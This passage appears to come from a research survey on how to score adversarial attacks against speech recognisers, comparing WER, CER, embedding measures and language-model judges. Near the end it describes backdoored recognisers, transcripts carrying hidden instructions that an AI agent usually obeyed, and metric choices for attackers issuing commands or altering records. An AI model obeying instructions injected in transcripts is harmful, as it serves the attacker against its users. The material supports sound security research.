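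Readers and language models can also repair many errors. In *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments*, Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025) used GPT-4 to correct transcripts of people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech unclear. The corrections lowered the WER from 31.1% to 24.3% for a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on such speech, but raised it from 34.7% to 41.0% for Whisper.

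Part of that rise may come from the format of GPT-4's answers. In one failure, the speaker said "open Duolingo" and the recogniser wrote "open gulamnba". GPT-4 repeated this text, added the label "corrected text" and then wrote "open gym NBA", which gave a WER of 300%. The WER would have been 100% without the repetition and the label.

If attacked transcripts behave in the same way, two attacks with equal WERs can do very different amounts of harm. A language model could recover what was said from a CTC model's garbled words, but not from a fluent sentence that Whisper invented.

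### How measures of meaning work

The most common alternative compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. SemDist, the measure that Kim and colleagues tested, is one minus the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the reference and the hypothesis:

$$\mathrm{SemDist} = 1 - \frac{e_{\text{ref}} \cdot e_{\text{hyp}}}{\|e_{\text{ref}}\|\,\|e_{\text{hyp}}\|}$$

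In the simplest version, each text's embedding is the average of its token embeddings. Another version matches each token with the most similar one in the other text, much as BERTScore does. Kim and colleagues multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read, so "set a alarm" scores 0.7 and "cancel an alarm" scores 38.0.

A weighted edit distance keeps the alignment of words but makes some errors cost more than others. With $w(r)$ for the importance of a reference word and $c(r,h)$ for how badly the word $h$ replaces it, the rate for substitutions is

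$$\frac{\sum_{\text{errors}} w(r)\, c(r,h)}{\sum_{r} w(r)}$$

Suppose "off" has a weight of 5, "kitchen" and "light" 2 each, "turn" 1 and "the" 0. If every substitution has $c = 1$, the reversed command scores 5/10 and the misspelt one 9/10, so the misspelt command still wrongly scores higher. The order changes only if misspellings also have a lower $c$. With $c = 0.1$ for each, the misspelt command scores 0.9/10, or 9%. *Semantic-WER* (2021) bases its weights on the distance in meaning between words and the effect of missing a name, and lets users set weights for particular words. However, results calculated with different weights are not comparable.

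A simpler option is to count errors only in names, numbers or other chosen words. One can also use an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. If the reference and the transcript each imply the other, they should mean the same thing.

A language model can also judge the transcript directly. *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of speech in African languages, has a model score the transcript 1 if the meaning survives, 0.5 if part of it survives, and 0 if it is lost. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses a yes-or-no judgement. Because such judgements can vary, it repeats them and swaps the order of the texts.

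Finally, one can test what happens next instead of scoring the transcript, for example by checking whether a device carries out the command or a summary still contains the decision. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks models that take in video, sound and text, counts an attack as successful only if a language model judged the answer correct before the attack and incorrect after it. This keeps the system's ordinary mistakes out of the success rate.

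### Do these measures agree with people?

Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, showed 119 people a reference and two transcripts, without the audio, and asked which transcript was better. The 1,000 comparisons used transcripts of read English from four recognisers. All annotators agreed on 48% of the comparisons, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. When they all agreed, the transcript they chose had the lower WER 75.5% of the time and the lower CER 86.3% of the time. The best version of SemDist did slightly better than the CER, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend the CER as the default, with a measure of meaning as a second check.

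*Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a similar French dataset and added language models as judges. Each model received a prompt with one worked example and an instruction to explain its choice. The table shows the results where all annotators agreed, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

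| Measure | Same choice as people | Tie | Same choice, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 23% | 82% |
| CER | 77% | 17% | 93% |
| Best SemDist | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 94% | not reported | – |

Much of the gap between edit distance and the other measures therefore comes from ties. The tied pairs may be harder than the rest, so the last column probably overstates how well the WER and the CER perform. But ties matter less when comparing two attacks over thousands of recordings than when choosing between two transcripts. The choice of judge also matters, since Qwen3.5-35B, whose weights are public, agreed with people 92% of the time and the smallest Qwen model only 50%.

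The CER does not always do better than the WER. Kim and colleagues collected about 71,000 ratings from people who listened to voice commands and dictation. The ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the WER, 0.14 with the CER and 0.59 with the best SemDist. It is unclear why the CER did so badly. The correlations with whether an assistant recognised what the user wanted were 0.33 for the WER, 0.32 for the CER and 0.38 for the best SemDist. A measure that matches people's opinions much better than the WER may thus predict what a machine does with the transcript only slightly better.

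All these transcripts came from ordinary recognition, and the four English recognisers had WERs of only 3% to 8%. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical conversations, comes closer to the error rates under attack. It used 298 selected patient utterances with an average WER of 51%. Two clinicians judged whether each error would change their understanding of the patient's condition, and whether the clinical impact would be minimal or significant. They gave the same label in 79% of cases and settled the rest together. The table shows Kendall correlations between some automatic measures and the final labels for 278 of the utterances. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and the signs are adjusted so that a higher value is always better.

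| Measure | Correlation with clinical impact |
|---|---|
| WER | 0.21 |
| CER | 0.23 |
| Weighted edit distance | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.23 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.32 |
| Best entailment model | 0.42 |

Weighting the words hardly helped, and even the best of these measures is a weak guide to clinical harm. One pair of examples resembles the kitchen commands. A doctor asked a patient with breathing trouble about swelling lips and a closing throat. The patient said "not throat", but the recogniser wrote "not so", an error that the clinicians rated as having a significant impact although the WER was only 12%. In another conversation, "been feeling fine actually" became "it's sitting fine actually", which was harmless in context but had a WER of 33%. The harmless error scored worse on all 28 automatic measures in the comparison. Ellis and colleagues picked the pair to illustrate the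 problem, so it does not show how often this happens.

Their language model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated both examples as the clinicians did. On 50 test cases it matched the final labels 90% of the time, compared with 94% and 80% for the two clinicians' original labels. An automatic procedure had tuned the prompt on other labelled cases from the same study. With that prompt, Gemini's agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) averaged 0.79 over repeated runs, but GPT-5 reached only 0.46 and a small Llama model 0.14. A judge therefore needs testing on the kind of speech and harm it will be used to rate.

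The same is true of formulas fitted to human ratings. Phukon and colleagues combined entailment, BERTScore and similarity of sound, with weights of 0.40, 0.28 and 0.32. Their score had a correlation of 0.89 with six people's ratings of 100 transcripts. On the clinical data, Ellis and colleagues measured a Kendall correlation of 0.39 for this score, slightly below that of the best entailment model alone. Kendall correlations tend to be lower than the usual kind, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.89. For *WAXAL*, the correlation between the judge and native speakers was 0.71, on only 99 samples in Akan and Amharic.

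### Attacks that use a measure of meaning

Few attacks on recognisers have optimised anything like these measures. Zhang and colleagues call their attack "semantic" but score it by the WER, assuming that a higher rate means more corrupted content. Aravindhan and colleagues used embedding similarity to guide a search, but the noise was loud enough for anyone to hear.

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues come closest to measuring harm. They score the share of content words that remain in the transcript, after removing function words and reducing the others to their dictionary form. The attack's search can stop once at most half of the content words remain and the estimated audio quality is high enough.

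This score does badly on the kitchen commands. It removes function words, including "on". If it also removes "off", which is in many standard lists, "turn on the kitchen light" keeps all three content words and counts as perfectly preserved. "Turn of the kitchin lite" keeps only one of the three, "turn".

The attack's success rate is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changed, because any change in the transcript counts as a success. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues measured the change in meaning separately, with sentence embeddings. The average distance was 0.44 for their attack, which optimises a content-word score, and 0.87 for ordinary PGD. PGD had access to gradients and did not stop early, so the comparison is uneven. Listeners also rated PGD's audio lower (3.7 against 4.8 out of 5). Still, their attack changed the meaning less than PGD did, so there is no evidence yet that optimising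 a content-word score makes an attack more harmful.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* optimises the probability of a fixed wording but measures success by embedding similarity and entailment. For each target phrase, ChatGPT wrote six paraphrases, and the lowest score among them became the threshold for success. "Shame on you" has an embedding similarity of 0.56 with "Have you no shame?" and 0.05 with a sentence about a late bus.

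An attacker who accepts any wording can also choose which one to target. The researchers had the model translate a phrase through several languages and back, and chose the version that appeared most often. For instance, "Are you crazy?" can replace "Are you insane?" if the model produces it more readily.

### How a measure of meaning can be fooled

The late bus is an easy test because the sentence has nothing to do with shame. A sentence that reverses the original meaning is a harder test. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that embedding similarity mostly reflects the topic, which is the same in "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white". Phukon and colleagues point out that BERTScore gives 0.87 to "The project deadline is flexible" and "The project deadline is not flexible".

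*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) attributes the problem to how people write. A reversal usually adds or swaps one word and keeps the rest, while a faithful restatement replaces most of the words. In its data, word overlap (shared words divided by distinct words across both texts) was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. For the kitchen commands, overlap with the original is 0.67 for "turn on the kitchen light" and 0.25 for the misspelt version. A measure that partly follows word overlap will therefore tend to be wrong in the same way as the WER.

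An attacker who maximises such a measure would tend to miss reversals, because they score as small changes. The search might instead find transcripts that are unusual for the embedding model but clear to a person, and a high score would then not imply that the meaning was lost.

Attacks on the measures themselves can succeed, at least against older measures. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a search that damages a correct text step by step, each time choosing the change that keeps BERTScore highest. In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), existing text attacks succeeded most often against measures trained on human ratings, less often against BERTScore and least often against simple measures of word overlap. Some altered texts had become less faithful or less grammatical, so a changed score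 was not always a mistake. These attackers could edit the text directly, whereas an audio attacker can only use texts that they can make the recogniser produce.

A language model judge may also be vulnerable to instructions in the attacked transcript. In the backdoor experiment by Krčo and colleagues, an AI agent usually obeyed an instruction hidden in a transcript. An attacker who can insert a phrase could give the judge instructions in the same way, though nobody seems to have tried this. Scoring an attack with a measure it did not optimise, and having people read a sample of the transcripts, is safer.

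### What each attacker would want to measure

An attacker who wants to disrupt transcription can measure success with the WER, preferably capped, and check whether a language model can repair the transcript. Counting only empty transcripts misses other disruption. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* found, using the WER, that its attack could still disrupt transcripts at quieter levels, where it silenced Whisper less often. An attacker who wants to evade moderation or keyword search needs to know how many of the relevant terms remain in the transcript, regardless of errors in other words.

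Someone who wants to hide speech from eavesdroppers has to consider the best transcript that anyone can get. An average WER of 80% offers little protection if the correctly transcribed words include a name and an address. *CLEAR* (2026) runs several recognisers on the protected audio and treats agreement between them as a sign of leakage, so it needs no reference text. It can also warn the user which words may have leaked. It could miss a leak if only one recogniser recovers the speech, because the recognisers would still disagree. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which protects live speech with a universal perturbation, notes that incoherent transcripts could alert an eavesdropper. A fluent but wrong transcript would therefore hide the speech better than an incoherent one with the same WER.

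An attacker who issues commands needs the device to carry them out. If the target is "open the front door", the transcripts "open front door" and "open the front drawer" both have a WER of 25% against it, but only the first is likely to open the door. Exact match would count both as failures. The most direct measure is the share of attempts in which the device does what the attacker wanted.

An attacker who alters a record wants a low error rate. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) reports that attacks inserting a single negation into a command all succeeded, in both English and German. The attacker chose the altered sentence in advance, so the attacks required no measure of meaning.

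Changing the meaning of whatever a person says is harder than suppressing the transcript. With the same speaker and the same budget, Krčo and colleagues' backdoor suppressed the transcript 90.2% of the time but reversed the meaning only 35.0% of the time. If a suppressed transcript is empty, its WER is 100%, while adding one "not" to a 20-word sentence gives a WER of 5%. Judged by WER, the suppression would be 20 times as damaging, even though a reversed meaning is harder to notice than a missing transcript. An attacker who wants to change the meaning should measure how often the intended change appears and, separately, the WER of the rest of the transcript, which should stay as close as possible to its value without the attack.
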